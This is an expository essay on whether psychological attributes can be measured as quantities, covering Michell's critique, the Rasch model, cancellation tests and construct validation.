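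Michell borrows the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison of science to a crossword, where each answer has to fit both its clue and the answers that cross it. He says psychometricians have written "quantitative" in the first twelve-letter space and pasted their own clue over the real one.

### Why psychologists wanted quantities

Michell traces the assumption that psychological attributes are quantities to an old belief, which he calls Pythagoreanism, that everything in nature is fundamentally quantitative. In the seventeenth century this belief helped make physics a science of measurement, but it excluded psychology from quantitative science. Descartes held that physical things have only measurable properties, and that colours and other qualities nobody could measure exist only in the mind. Two centuries later, Fechner's methods for measuring sensations seemed to make psychology quantitative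 too. The founders of the new science had little to gain by asking whether sensations were quantities.

In 1918 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote, "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount." His former student Truman Kelley added in 1929 that a useful measuring device comes first and what it measures comes second. But Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, draws attention to an overlooked comment by Binet, who constructed the first intelligence scale. Binet said that his scale did not measure intelligence and only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities.

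Psychologists also had financial reasons to claim that they were measuring. Schools, employers and the military used tests, and calling the tests measurements made them sound scientific. After the Second World War, governments spent far more on research, and psychologists had to compete for grants with established sciences. Michell argues that they copied the outward signs of rigour, including Stevens's scales, and that admitting doubts about whether they were measuring anything would have hurt their chances of funding.

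This history gives psychologists a motive for not asking whether the attributes they study are quantities, but a bad motive doesn't make their assumption false. Some of the neglect may also have a simpler cause, since people with a useful tool may never ask how it works, especially if the only way to find out involves difficult mathematics. As Michell himself points out, a test can predict well without measuring a quantity. If 80% of high scorers finish a training course and only 40% of low scorers do, an employer has a good reason to use the test, whatever kind of attribute lies behind the scores.

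Michell once called psychometricians' practice a pretence but later preferred "pathological", because he didn't think they intended to deceive anyone. He says that any group of psychometricians could clear itself of the charge by admitting that nobody knows whether the attributes are quantities, and that the group is provisionally assuming they are until someone investigates. Thermometer makers also relied on an unproven assumption, but De Luc, Dalton and Regnault argued about it in print and designed experiments to test it.

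This demand is modest, and psychometricians have few good excuses for not meeting it. In *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) reply that the charge is largely irrelevant to item response models, which relate each answer to a person's ability and the difficulty of the question. But Michell found that textbooks on these models typically list three assumptions, which do not include the assumption that ability is a quantity. When a model doesn't fit the data, researchers usually question one of the listed assumptions rather than whether ability is a quantity.

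The statistician Cosma Shalizi largely accepts Michell's history but thinks his idea of measurement is too narrow. In his review of Michell's book *Measurement in Psychology*, Shalizi points out that rotations around different axes don't add like lengths. If you tip a book forwards and then turn it to the left, it ends up facing a different way than if you turn it first. Biologists who sequence a genome also seem to be measuring something, though the result is a string of letters. Shalizi would therefore let psychologists use any mathematical structure they can show that the attributes they study have. This gives them more ways to succeed, but it doesn't excuse those who say that intelligence varies along one dimension, like length, without ever checking.

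### From sensations to depression

Michell's second criticism goes back to von Kries's attack on Fechner's scale of sensation. Von Kries thought that each increase in a sensation differs in kind from the others, so that comparing two of them makes no more sense than asking what length is equal to a second. The French mathematician Jules Tannery gave the example of holding an object while it gets hotter. At some point the warmth becomes pain, so the last increase is not just more warmth. The psychologist Edwin Boring later called this criticism the quantity objection.

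Stevens found a different fault in Fechner's scale. He asked people to judge when one sound was twice as loud as another, or one weight half as heavy, and found that just noticeable differences varied in size when measured by these judgments (Luchetti, 2024, *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*). This counts against Fechner's unit but doesn't support von Kries, because the differences can be unequal only if they have sizes to compare.

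Michell extends the objection to abilities, traits and attitudes. He says that the differences between degrees of a quantity are all of the same kind. For example, the differences between 1 and 2 centimetres and between 2 and 4 centimetres are both lengths, and the second is longer. The degrees of an ordinal attribute, he argues, are alike enough for us to rank them, but the differences between them are of different kinds.

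The philosopher Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, illustrates this with depression. Suppose a moderately depressed patient has all the problems of a mildly depressed one and is also more vulnerable to anxiety. A severely depressed patient has all of those problems and is also more prone to suicidal thoughts. We can rank the three because each has all the problems of the previous one and an additional one. But the gap between mild and moderate is the greater vulnerability to anxiety, and the gap between moderate and severe is the greater proneness to suicidal thoughts. If the gaps consist of nothing else, neither is larger, and they aren't equal either.

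A questionnaire might give these patients totals of 10, 15 and 20, and a researcher who averages such totals treats the two gaps as equal. If Michell is right, a better questionnaire wouldn't help, because depression has no definite amounts to measure. This is different from not knowing an amount that exists. When people can see that one crowd is larger than another but not by how much, each crowd still contains a definite number of people.

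Michell's own main example is a scale of how independently elderly people can live. It lists twelve abilities, such as climbing stairs, bathing and getting dressed, which people typically lose in a certain order as they age. Someone who can do everything another person can, and at least one thing more, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from no longer being able to bathe alone. "There is no homogeneous stuff, independence," he writes, only the set of abilities. He makes the same argument about mathematics. A child who moves from easy sums to harder ones may need to learn to carry digits, while a child who moves on to word problems has to learn to turn a story into an equation.

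In some passages Michell says only that this is a prima facie reason to think psychological attributes are ordinal. He needs to be that cautious because he has always insisted that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question. If thinking about symptoms could settle it, the tests he blames psychometricians for neglecting would be unnecessary.

### Four versions of the objection

Critics of a depression questionnaire often say only that its points may not mark equal steps in depression. That is a complaint about the questionnaire, and it could be true even if depression were a quantity. The quantity objection is about whether depression itself is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi finds four versions of this objection, which Boring and others had treated as one.

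| Version | Why the attribute is supposedly not a quantity |
|---|---|
| Extensiveness | Objects don't get their degree of it from the degrees of their parts |
| Conceivability | We can't conceive of its degrees as adding up |
| Homogeneity | Its degrees, or the differences between them, are of different kinds |
| Causal bases | Different causes produce its different degrees, so it is not homogeneous |

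Length is extensive, because a rod's length is the sum of the lengths of its parts. Boring took the objection to be that sensations are not extensive, since a strong sensation does not contain weaker ones as a heavy weight contains lighter ones. But temperature isn't extensive either. If you divide a bath at 40 °C in half, each half is still at 40 °C. In the Middle Ages, followers of Aristotle opposed quantifying heat, arguing that two hot bodies brought together do not make a greater heat. They were right about the bodies, but temperature can still be quantified, because the difference between 20 °C and 40 °C is the sum of two differences of 10 degrees.

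The conceivability version depends too much on who is doing the conceiving. Von Kries expected anyone who thought about it impartially to agree that sensations can't have sizes, but Fechner had thought about it for years and disagreed. To persuade him, von Kries would have needed a reason why nobody should think of sensations as quantities.

Tannery supported his example of the hot object by saying that warmth and pain involve different nerves, which is an argument from causal bases. But many attributes have different causes in different cases. One animal may be better at surviving than another because it has longer legs, and a third may do better still because it has sharper sight. Larroulet Philippi thinks it would be at least controversial to rule out quantifying all such attributes for this reason alone.

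Homogeneity is the most plausible version, and the one Michell defends. Something like it must be true, because we can compare two increases only if they are increases in the same thing. But nobody has said how alike the increases have to be. Tannery admitted that the sensations between mild warmth and pain differ less in kind than mild warmth and pain themselves do. He didn't explain why small differences in kind should prevent measurement, or how large they must be to prevent it.

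### The symptoms or what causes them

Larroulet Philippi's main reply is that Michell misdescribes what many psychometricians hope to measure. Michell treats independence as just a set of abilities, and on the same view depression would be just a set of symptoms. But many psychometricians who hope to measure depression think it causes the symptoms. If they are right, the symptoms can differ in kind while the depression that causes them differs only in amount.

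Effects that differ in kind can still have a quantity behind them, as the history of earthquake measurement shows. Before the 1930s, people mostly judged the size of an earthquake by its effects, on scales such as Mercalli's. Only a few people might notice a weak earthquake, while a stronger one might bring down plaster and a very strong one might open cracks in the ground. These effects differ in kind at least as much as anxiety and suicidal thoughts do, but seismologists later found a quantity behind them.

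Michell's description also implies that independence isn't even ordinal if people often lose their abilities in different orders, a consequence he may not want. Suppose one elderly woman can climb stairs but can't dress herself, and another can dress herself but can't climb stairs. Neither can do everything the other can, so by Michell's rule neither is more independent, nor are they equally independent. An ordinal attribute should put everyone in order. Michell had noticed something similar about tests. In his 2000 paper he pointed out that one pupil clearly does better than another if she correctly answers every question the other does and at least one more, but that many pairs of pupils can't be compared this way. He could accept that only some pairs of patients can be ranked by how depressed they are. That would be much more radical than concluding that depression is ordinal, because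 a clinic could not put all its patients in order of severity.

Larroulet Philippi argues that optimists who say a quantity lies behind the symptoms have to describe it precisely enough to test whether it exists, as Charles Richter did for earthquakes in 1935. Richter provisionally treated an earthquake's size as whatever makes a certain type of seismometer swing more widely, once we have allowed for everything else that affects the swing. He corrected for distance and used only earthquakes and instruments in Southern California so that other conditions would be roughly similar.

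This led to predictions that could have failed. After the correction for distance, instruments in different places should give the same earthquake the same magnitude. The ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should also be the same at every distance. If the swings are 30 and 3 millimetres at 100 kilometres from each earthquake, they might shrink to 6 and 0.6 at 300 kilometres, but the first should still be ten times the second. Swings of 6 and 2 would mean that something was wrong with Richter's assumptions. When he and others later tried to extend the scale beyond California, they found problems and learned more about how earthquakes work.

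Larroulet Philippi thinks the Lexile programme for reading allows similar tests. Suppose one child answers 90% of the questions on an easy text correctly and another answers 75%. Their odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the first child's odds are three times as good. The programme predicts the same ratio on a harder text, so if the first child answers 75% correctly there, the second should answer 50%. Larroulet Philippi claims only that such predictions are specific enough to be proved wrong, not that the programme has succeeded in measuring reading ability.

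Someone who thinks depression is a quantity would have to do the same. Because depression can slow people's movements, she might propose that its severity is whatever slows them after she has allowed for age, illness and medication. She would then have to predict how the differences between patients should compare from one task to another. Larroulet Philippi reports that several methodologists complain that most psychometricians do nothing like this. They say psychometricians apply ready-made statistical models to whatever they are studying and don't use the results to improve their theories.

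He and Michell largely agree on this point. Michell says that psychological theories sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but none explains what would make a question require exactly twice as much ability. He quotes the psychometrician Susan Embretson, who finds it "difficult to envision for most psychological constructs" how anyone could obtain a natural unit. So optimists can reasonably reject Michell's conclusion that depression is not a quantity, but most of them don't yet have good enough grounds to assume that it is one.

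### Whether psychologists can control enough

Günter Trendler is pessimistic for a different reason. In 2009 he argued that psychologists will never measure mental attributes because they can't control the causes of behaviour well enough. He compared them with physicists such as Georg Ohm, who worked out the law relating electric current to voltage and resistance. Ohm's first batteries gave an unsteady voltage, so he replaced them with a thermocouple, which was much steadier. He could then change the wire and see how this affected the needle that showed the current.

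Suppose a psychologist wants to do the same for school tests, on the theory that a pupil's performance depends on ability and motivation. To find out how much extra motivation makes up for a given lack of ability, she has to bring several pupils to the same level of motivation and keep them there. She can offer them all the same prize, but they won't all want it equally. If she repeats the test, they will have had practice and may be bored. If Trendler is right, she will never find the laws she needs to measure either attribute, even if both are quantities.

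Markus and Borsboom (2012), in *The cat came back*, reply that Trendler seems to confuse what must be true for measurement to be possible with what researchers must know. A thermometer maker needed mercury to expand regularly, but didn't have to know that it did before making a thermometer. They also think Trendler's argument, if it worked, would rule out qualitative psychology as well as measurement. A psychologist who says that loneliness makes people depressed, without saying by how much, also has to separate loneliness from poverty, illness and every other possible cause.

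A reader commenting on *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* objects that Trendler sets a standard that even physics cannot meet. The commenter takes him to require that equal amounts of an attribute always produce the same reading, and points out that even Ohm's needles never pointed in exactly the same direction twice. Researchers can allow for random variation by assuming that each level of ability produces a range of scores. The commenter adds that psychologists who study perception and memory have long run carefully controlled experiments, and have methods for checking whether a change in conditions affects only the process they meant to change. Trendler's argument is more convincing for traits such as extraversion, which experimenters can hardly change.

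Earthquakes are an even better counterexample. Richter could not set off earthquakes of a chosen size or hold the rocks constant, so he chose comparable cases and corrected for differences. The quantity he proposed still passed tests that it could have failed. Researchers can therefore sometimes measure what they can't control. But seismologists already knew a good deal about waves and could record the ground's movement in millimetres, whereas psychologists studying depression mostly have people's answers to questions.

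Trendler accepts that a single successful measurement in psychology would refute him. Kyngdon, a critic who has written about the Lexile programme, suggests that psychologists may already have measured something. In his rejoinder, *Measurement in psychology*, Trendler focuses on this reply because, if correct, it would defeat every version of the quantity objection.

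## Whether item response models show that an ability is quantitative

Abilities such as reading or arithmetic are probably the first place to look for successful measurement in psychology. Psychologists often estimate them by fitting item response models to people's answers. Some psychologists think that when such a model fits, it turns a count of correct answers into a measurement with equal steps. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls the Rasch model, the simplest of these models, the "necessary and sufficient means" of doing this. If that is right, many test makers have already tested whether an ability is quantitative, which Michell accuses them of neglecting to do.

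### Three models of a correct answer

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960. It describes each person by one number, an ability θ, and each question, or item, by one number, a difficulty b:

P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A pupil whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a probability of 0.50 of answering correctly. The probability is 0.73 for a pupil one unit above the difficulty and 0.88 for a pupil two units above. The corresponding odds are 1 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the natural logarithm of the odds is the pupil's ability minus the item's difficulty, θ − b.

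The model assumes that all the items depend on a single ability, and that once we know a pupil's ability, her answer to one item doesn't help us predict her answer to another. It also assumes that every item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones equally sharply, so the curves relating ability to success are parallel. And it treats ability as a quantity, because θ − b has no meaning unless differences in ability have sizes.

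If all this is true, a researcher can compare two items without knowing how able the pupils are. For example, if two items have difficulties of 0 and 1, and a pupil gets exactly one of them right, the odds that it was the easier one are 2.7 to 1. These odds are the same for weak and strong pupils because θ cancels out. The researcher can compare two pupils in the same way, whichever items they answered. The total number of correct answers also contains all the information about a pupil's ability that is in the answers. According to *Application of the Rasch measurement model in rehabilitation research and practice*, no other item response model with a fixed formula has this last property.

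In the 1940s, Louis Guttman described a model without any error, in which a pupil gets every item below her ability right and every item above it wrong. With three items there are eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers, but the model allows only four: none right, only the easiest, the two easiest, or all three. Real answers rarely fit the model. When they do, we can put the pupils and items in order, but we can't tell how far apart they are.

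Robert Mokken's models, from 1971, allow for error but do not use Rasch's formula. The basic version requires only that the probability of a correct answer never falls as ability rises. It would permit three increasingly able pupils to have probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, or of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.99. A researcher can therefore use Mokken's models to rank pupils without assuming that ability is a quantity.

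### Testing several assumptions at once

Borsboom and Mellenbergh replied to Michell's charge that psychometrics is pathological. They accept the charge against classical test theory, the older approach to scoring tests. That theory defines a person's true score as the average she would get if she took the test infinitely many times, with each attempt independent of the others. We can imagine such an average for any test, including one that measures pupils' heads, so no result could show that the theory is false.

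Item response models can fail. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement with error added. The two attributes are ability (θ) and the easiness of an item (−b), which jointly determine the probability of a correct answer. Their effects add because the logarithm of the odds is θ − b. Any table of exact Rasch probabilities therefore satisfies double cancellation, the condition that the rats' running speeds violated. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also argue that adding error to the original theory of conjoint measurement leads to something like the Rasch model.

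They concede that researchers can't use the model to test only whether ability is a quantity, because a poor fit may instead mean that the items depend on two abilities or that the curves have another shape. But they regard this as normal in science, citing the Quine–Duhem thesis that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. Researchers often reject item response models that fit badly, and doing so puts the assumption of quantity in doubt along with the model's other assumptions. Researchers can also choose models that sort people into classes instead of placing them along a line.

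Borsboom and Mellenbergh also think that Michell's own realism should make him less attached to cancellation tests. Suppose one item on an intelligence test leads some of the cleverest people to look for a more complicated answer than the intended one. That item could be easier than a second item for most people but harder for the cleverest. The effects of ability and easiness would then not add, even if intelligence were a quantity and cleverer people still did better on both items. A realist should expect some departures like this, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the curves relating ability to success on each item were all exactly parallel.

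This is a good reason not to treat a failed cancellation test as proof that an ability isn't a quantity, but it weakens their first argument. If the curves are almost never exactly parallel, the Rasch model is almost never exactly true, and most real tests are not the probabilistic conjoint measurement they describe. Psychologists can let the slopes vary between items, but then they lose the simple additive structure that connected the model to conjoint measurement.

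### What a good fit leaves open

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, replied that he had accused psychometricians of pathological science, not their models. He also thinks Borsboom and Mellenbergh misread Pierre Duhem, the physicist after whom the thesis is partly named. Duhem allowed that a scientist who is confident of her other assumptions can blame a failed prediction on the one she doubts. Psychometricians could test in this way whether an ability is quantitative, but when a model fits badly, they usually blame their other assumptions.

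Psychometricians also usually write items by informal methods, try them out, and discard those that don't fit the model. If a test maker writes 60 items and keeps the 25 that fit best, the good fit of those 25 is weak evidence for the model. Michell adds that the remaining items might fit well even if only some pairs of people could be ordered on the attribute, because the test maker could pick out items that happen to form a strict order.

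Defenders of the Rasch model think it is right to make the data fit the model by removing items that don't fit. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* supports this approach on the ground that good measures should be close to additive. Some items should certainly be removed, such as one with a wrong answer in the scoring key, and researchers now use the Rasch model to find faulty questions in tests of AI systems (*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025)). Thermometer makers also rejected water as a fluid, but they could explain what was wrong with it. A test maker who drops all the word problems from a mathematics test because they don't fit may be removing part of what the school wanted to measure. She would have better evidence for the model if she could predict how hard new items would be, as the Lexile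 programme tries to do, and those items then fitted the model without any selection.

Even without selection, a good fit doesn't rule out that an attribute is merely ordinal. Michell wrote attitude statements whose meanings fixed their order but not the distances between them. The answers fitted an error-free model almost perfectly, and two later studies repeated the result. Other researchers have fitted the Rasch model to tasks based on Jean Piaget's stages of child development, although his theory is not quantitative. These cases show only that models can fit items designed to be ordinal. The attitudes and abilities behind the answers might still be quantities.

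Good fit to the Rasch model does not by itself show that pupils used any ability to answer the questions. If pupils answered true-or-false questions by tossing coins, the model would describe this process exactly, with every pupil's ability equal to every item's difficulty.

### How the shape of error gives ability its units

Michell's most important objection is that the quantitative information comes from random error. In his account, a pupil's performance on each attempt is her ability plus a random error, and she succeeds when the sum is at least as great as the item's difficulty. If there were no error, a correct answer would show only that her ability is at least as great as the difficulty. When there is error, the proportion of pupils of the same ability who succeed also shows how far their ability exceeds the difficulty, provided we know how the errors are distributed.

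The Rasch model assumes that error has a symmetrical distribution, which makes the step in ability from a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 as large as the step from 0.73 to 0.88. Other distributions can produce the same three probabilities with steps of different sizes. If pupils occasionally do much worse than usual, the second step might be 14% larger than the first. If they occasionally do much better than usual, it might be 25% smaller. (These figures come from two mirror-image forms of the Gumbel, a skewed distribution.) Psychometricians therefore get the sizes of steps in ability from an assumption about error, and Michell says error is what they know least about.

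They don't have to depend entirely on that assumption. If the cancellation conditions hold throughout a large enough table, the trade-offs between ability and easiness determine the relative sizes of the steps, just as the trade-offs between temperature and pressure did for a gas. Michell accepts this exception.

The reliance on error also leads to what Michell calls the Rasch paradox: removing error ought to improve a measurement, but here it leaves only order. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, explains it by supposing that test makers removed the error. The curves would get steeper. If they became five times as steep, pupils one and two units above an item's difficulty would have probabilities of success of about 0.993 and 0.99995 instead of 0.73 and 0.88. With no error at all, both pupils would be certain to succeed,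 and the model would become Guttman's, which only ranks pupils.

The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma answered that Guttman's model ignores the information in the intervals between one item's difficulty and the next. Heene objects that this assumes the intervals have sizes, which is the point in dispute. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) also argues, against Sijtsma, that the paradox is genuine.

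Error can reveal sizes without contradiction, though. A digital scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram will read 2 every time for a parcel weighing 2.3 kilograms. If the scale is on a shaking table that adds or subtracts up to half a kilogram, with every amount in that range equally likely, it will read 3 on 30% of attempts and 2 on the rest, and the average will be 2.3. When the table stops, the error disappears and the scale reads 2 every time again, so the average no longer shows the extra 0.3 kilograms.

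So the paradox is not a reason to reject the Rasch model. But we can learn the parcel's weight this way because we already know that weight is a quantity and we know how the shaking is distributed. Psychometricians usually don't know whether ability is a quantity or how the errors in test responses are distributed, so they still need to answer Michell's objection about the source of their numbers.

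### Two scales that predict the same answers

Psychometricians also have to choose between scales that the data cannot separate. If we write A for exp(θ) and D for exp(b), the Rasch model becomes

P(correct) = A / (A + D)

This is the same model, so it makes the same prediction for every pupil and every item. For an item with b = 0, and therefore D = 1, the two scales compare like this:

| θ | A | Probability of a correct answer |
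|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

Suppose Anna improves from the first row to the second and Ben from the second to the third. On the θ scale, both gain one unit. On the A scale, Anna gains 1.72 and Ben gains 4.67, nearly three times as much. Equal differences on the θ scale are equal ratios on the A scale, as with Thomson's two scales of temperature. Even if the model fitted perfectly, more answers could not show which scale's equal intervals represent equal differences in ability.

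The choice of scale matters to schools that judge teachers by how much their pupils improve, a practice called value-added assessment. On the θ scale, a teacher whose pupils all improve like Anna does as well as one whose pupils all improve like Ben, but on the A scale she does much worse. Ballou (2012), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that value-added assessment assumes equal gains in score represent equal amounts of learning, wherever pupils start. Test makers claim that item response models provide such scores. Ballou replies that they do so only if pupils and items have a conjoint additive structure, which is difficult to confirm.

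On both scales, Anna and Ben multiplied their odds of success on every item by the same factor. If the model were true, that would be a real regularity, like the equal efficiencies of two heat engines. But physicists could connect the efficiencies to a theory of heat and work. To say that Anna and Ben learned equal amounts, psychologists would need a theory of learning that explains why multiplying the odds by the same factor is an equal change in ability.

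Mike Linacre, a supporter of Rasch measurement, answers Michell differently. In an exchange with Ward, he says the model needs only an ordinal attribute, meaning one that some people have more of than others. That is a reasonable basis for a useful scale. But if ability is only ordinal, the equal steps are a property of the scale alone, so a researcher can't conclude that Anna and Ben gained equal amounts of ability.

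Heene reports an argument by Kyngdon that compares the Rasch model with a more flexible one, which allows for guessing and for different slopes. When both models fit the same answers, they agree only on the order of people's abilities, so a good fit may be evidence only of order.

### Cancellation tests on real answers

A few researchers have checked the cancellation conditions on real answers. They usually group people by total score and calculate the proportion of each group that got each item right. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) gives an invented example of a 20-item test on which 72% of people with a total of 9 answered one item correctly, but only 69% of those with a total of 14 did. This violates independence, because people with more ability should do better on every item. But if each group had only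 40 people, a difference of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer made the first attempt in 1979. They used data on 490 people released from prison, taken from a checklist for predicting parole violations, and concluded that the data did not satisfy the conditions, but they did not allow for chance. In 2001 George Karabatsos introduced a method that allowed for chance and applied it to part of the same data.

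Kyngdon then connected Karabatsos's approach to the Rasch model in *Plausible measurement analogies to some psychometric models of test performance* (2010), using the answers of 9,909 fourth-grade pupils to reading items from the Lexile programme. This work led Trendler to ask whether psychologists had finally succeeded. In an online discussion, *Finally the breakthrough?* (2011), Kyngdon replied that he wasn't sure it was a breakthrough. Trendler proposed splitting the pupils at random and checking that the items had the same difficulties in each group. That test is easy to pass, because random halves of a large group should give similar results whether or not the model is true. A harder test would be to check that the differences in difficulty between items are the same for the weakest readers as for the strongest.

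Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved Karabatsos's method and applied it to a reading test designed to support equal steps. The method draws thousands of small tables at random, each with three items and three total scores. For each cell, it estimates the range of proportions compatible with the cancellation conditions, allowing for chance, and counts how often the actual proportion falls outside that range. Student and Read report that the reading test had more than twice the rate of violations that Domingue found in similar data simulated from the Rasch model. In a dissertation with the same title, Domingue (2012) had found that a scale that seemed to pass under Karabatsos's method failed under the improved one.

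The comparison with simulated data is needed because even data generated by a Rasch model contain violations. In Student and Read's simulations, the average violation rate for such data ranged from about 3% to 20%, depending on the number of people, the number of items and how much the items varied in difficulty. Student and Read therefore fit the Rasch model to the real answers, simulate 100 new sets of answers from the fitted model, and reject the hypothesis of equal steps if the violation rate in the real answers is higher than about 95 of the simulated rates.

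They tried this on artificial tests of 50 items. Half the tests followed the Rasch model, and in the other half the slopes varied widely:

| People tested | Rasch tests wrongly rejected | Tests with varied slopes correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 97% |

The method worked very well with 1,000 people but missed nearly all the violations with 250, so finding no violations in a small study is not good evidence that there are none.

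Student and Read then analysed the answers of 1,000 students to 24 mathematics items from the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test. The rate of violations was 8.1%, compared with an average of 5.4% and a maximum of 6.9% in the simulated sets, so the answers clearly did not support equal steps under the Rasch model. Yet the statistics that researchers normally use to judge the model's fit were all within the accepted range. Karabatsos had noticed the same thing in 2001. These results strongly support the complaint that ordinary tests of fit are too insensitive to show that scores have equal steps.

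The Swedish result isn't evidence that mathematical ability is merely ordinal. Student and Read generated the answers to their artificial tests from an ability that was a quantity, and the method still correctly rejected some of those tests, only because their items had different slopes, which the Rasch model doesn't allow. Guessing can also produce violations. Borsboom and Mellenbergh were therefore right that an ability can be a quantity even when its effects don't add. A researcher who gets a result like the Swedish one has to find out which assumption failed.

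Most of these studies checked only independence and double cancellation, which are not sufficient for an additive scale. Karabatsos (2017), in *On Bayesian Testing of Additive Conjoint Measurement Axioms Using Synthetic Likelihood*, has since developed a single test of the whole series of cancellation conditions. Heene thinks psychologists need more direct experiments instead of more sophisticated models. He argues that if abilities are quantities whose effects add, the answers should satisfy the cancellation conditions once experimenters have controlled the error.

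How much a violation matters depends on how people use the scores. When Domingue simulated comparisons of schools and of teaching programmes, the distortions changed the results only slightly. Student and Read also expect many analyses to remain sound despite small violations, but they warn that unequal steps can seriously mislead researchers who study growth over time or ask whether a programme helps one group more than another.

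## Construct validation and its critics

Student and Read's method can show that a test's scores don't have equal steps. But it uses only people's answers to the test, so it can't show whether a mathematics test measures mathematics or reading. To find out what a test measures, psychologists compare its scores with other evidence, such as how people behave and how their friends describe them. In this process, called construct validation, they check whether the scores relate to that evidence as a theory of the construct predicts.

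Testers can sometimes validate a test without a theory. An employer who wants a test to predict sales can compare applicants' scores with what they later sell, and a teacher can make a fair spelling test by sampling the words she has taught. But most personality traits have no agreed standard of this sort. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a psychologist who uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a figure are compulsively rigid. The psychiatrist has rated one patient as rigid who doesn't count the dots. Asked why, the psychiatrist says that the man was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be just as good, or as poor, a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters.

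### Testing a test together with a theory

Cronbach and Meehl's solution was to make the test part of a theory. The theory consists of laws, often rough and statistical ones, that connect the construct with other constructs and with things people can observe. They called such a set of laws a nomological network. A very small network for the anxiety questionnaire might contain three laws:

1. People with more anxiety get higher totals on the questionnaire.
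2. People with more anxiety expect bad outcomes more often.
3. People who expect bad outcomes more often take longer to fall asleep the night before an exam.

If these connections are strong enough, students with higher totals should take longer to fall asleep before an exam. The prediction involves only totals and minutes, so a psychologist can test it without already knowing anyone's level of anxiety. This is how Cronbach and Meehl hoped to avoid the coordination problem.

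If the prediction succeeds, it supports all three laws together. If it fails, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the theory may be wrong, or the psychologist may have designed the study badly. She can revise the questionnaire or the theory, and Cronbach and Meehl call her choice a gamble about where further effort will be productive. But she has to test the revision on fresh data, because she designed it to fit the old data, so it would fit them even if it were false. They also warn that thinking "so much the worse for the theory" whenever a test and a theory disagree leads to delusion, unless the test maker goes on to find a better theory.

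A single success is weak evidence, because many constructs could explain it. In Cronbach and Meehl's main example, which is invented, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students have more reason to sweat. But the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, and 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock disrupts his thinking. They hardly correlate at all with social class, career plans or values. Ambition would explain the sweating but not the effect of the shocks, and if the test measured ambition, scores should have correlated with career plans.

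High correlations can be a sign that a test measures the wrong thing or only part of the construct. A scale of attitudes to the church should give churchgoers higher scores than other people, but if it separated the two groups perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance instead of attitude. Questions with nearly the same meaning will also produce very consistent answers but miss much of the construct.

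Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists should estimate how far a test measures a construct, rather than declare it valid. Suppose a theorist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can account for, so at least 16% of the consistent variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, a tentative minimum for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%. The lower figure is too high if the test and the puzzle share something else, such as a need for patience.

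Half a century before Chang, Cronbach and Meehl compared trust in intelligence tests with the way people came to correct touch with thermometers. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgments. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers. But people trusted thermometers over touch because thermometers gave more regular results and helped them discover laws. To trust an IQ score over three teachers, psychologists need reasons like these, not just the test's age and fame.

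### Separating a trait from the method

Two questionnaires can agree just because both are questionnaires, since some people tick "often" for everything and others want to make a good impression. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods to see how much of the agreement comes from the method.

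Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety and irritability in 500 people. Each person fills in a questionnaire, and a friend rates him or her on the same two traits. The psychologist gets these invented correlations, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Anxiety, own answers | Irritability, own answers | Anxiety, friend | Irritability, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, own answers | (0.90) | | | |
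| Irritability, own answers | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| Anxiety, friend | 0.45 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Irritability, friend | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.55 | (0.86) |

People's own answers correlate with their friends' ratings of the same trait, at 0.45 for anxiety and 0.50 for irritability. Campbell and Fiske call such agreement between different methods convergent evidence. A test should also correlate only weakly with measures of other traits, which they call discriminant evidence. The table shows this as well, since people's answers about either trait correlate 0.20 or less with their friends' ratings of the other.

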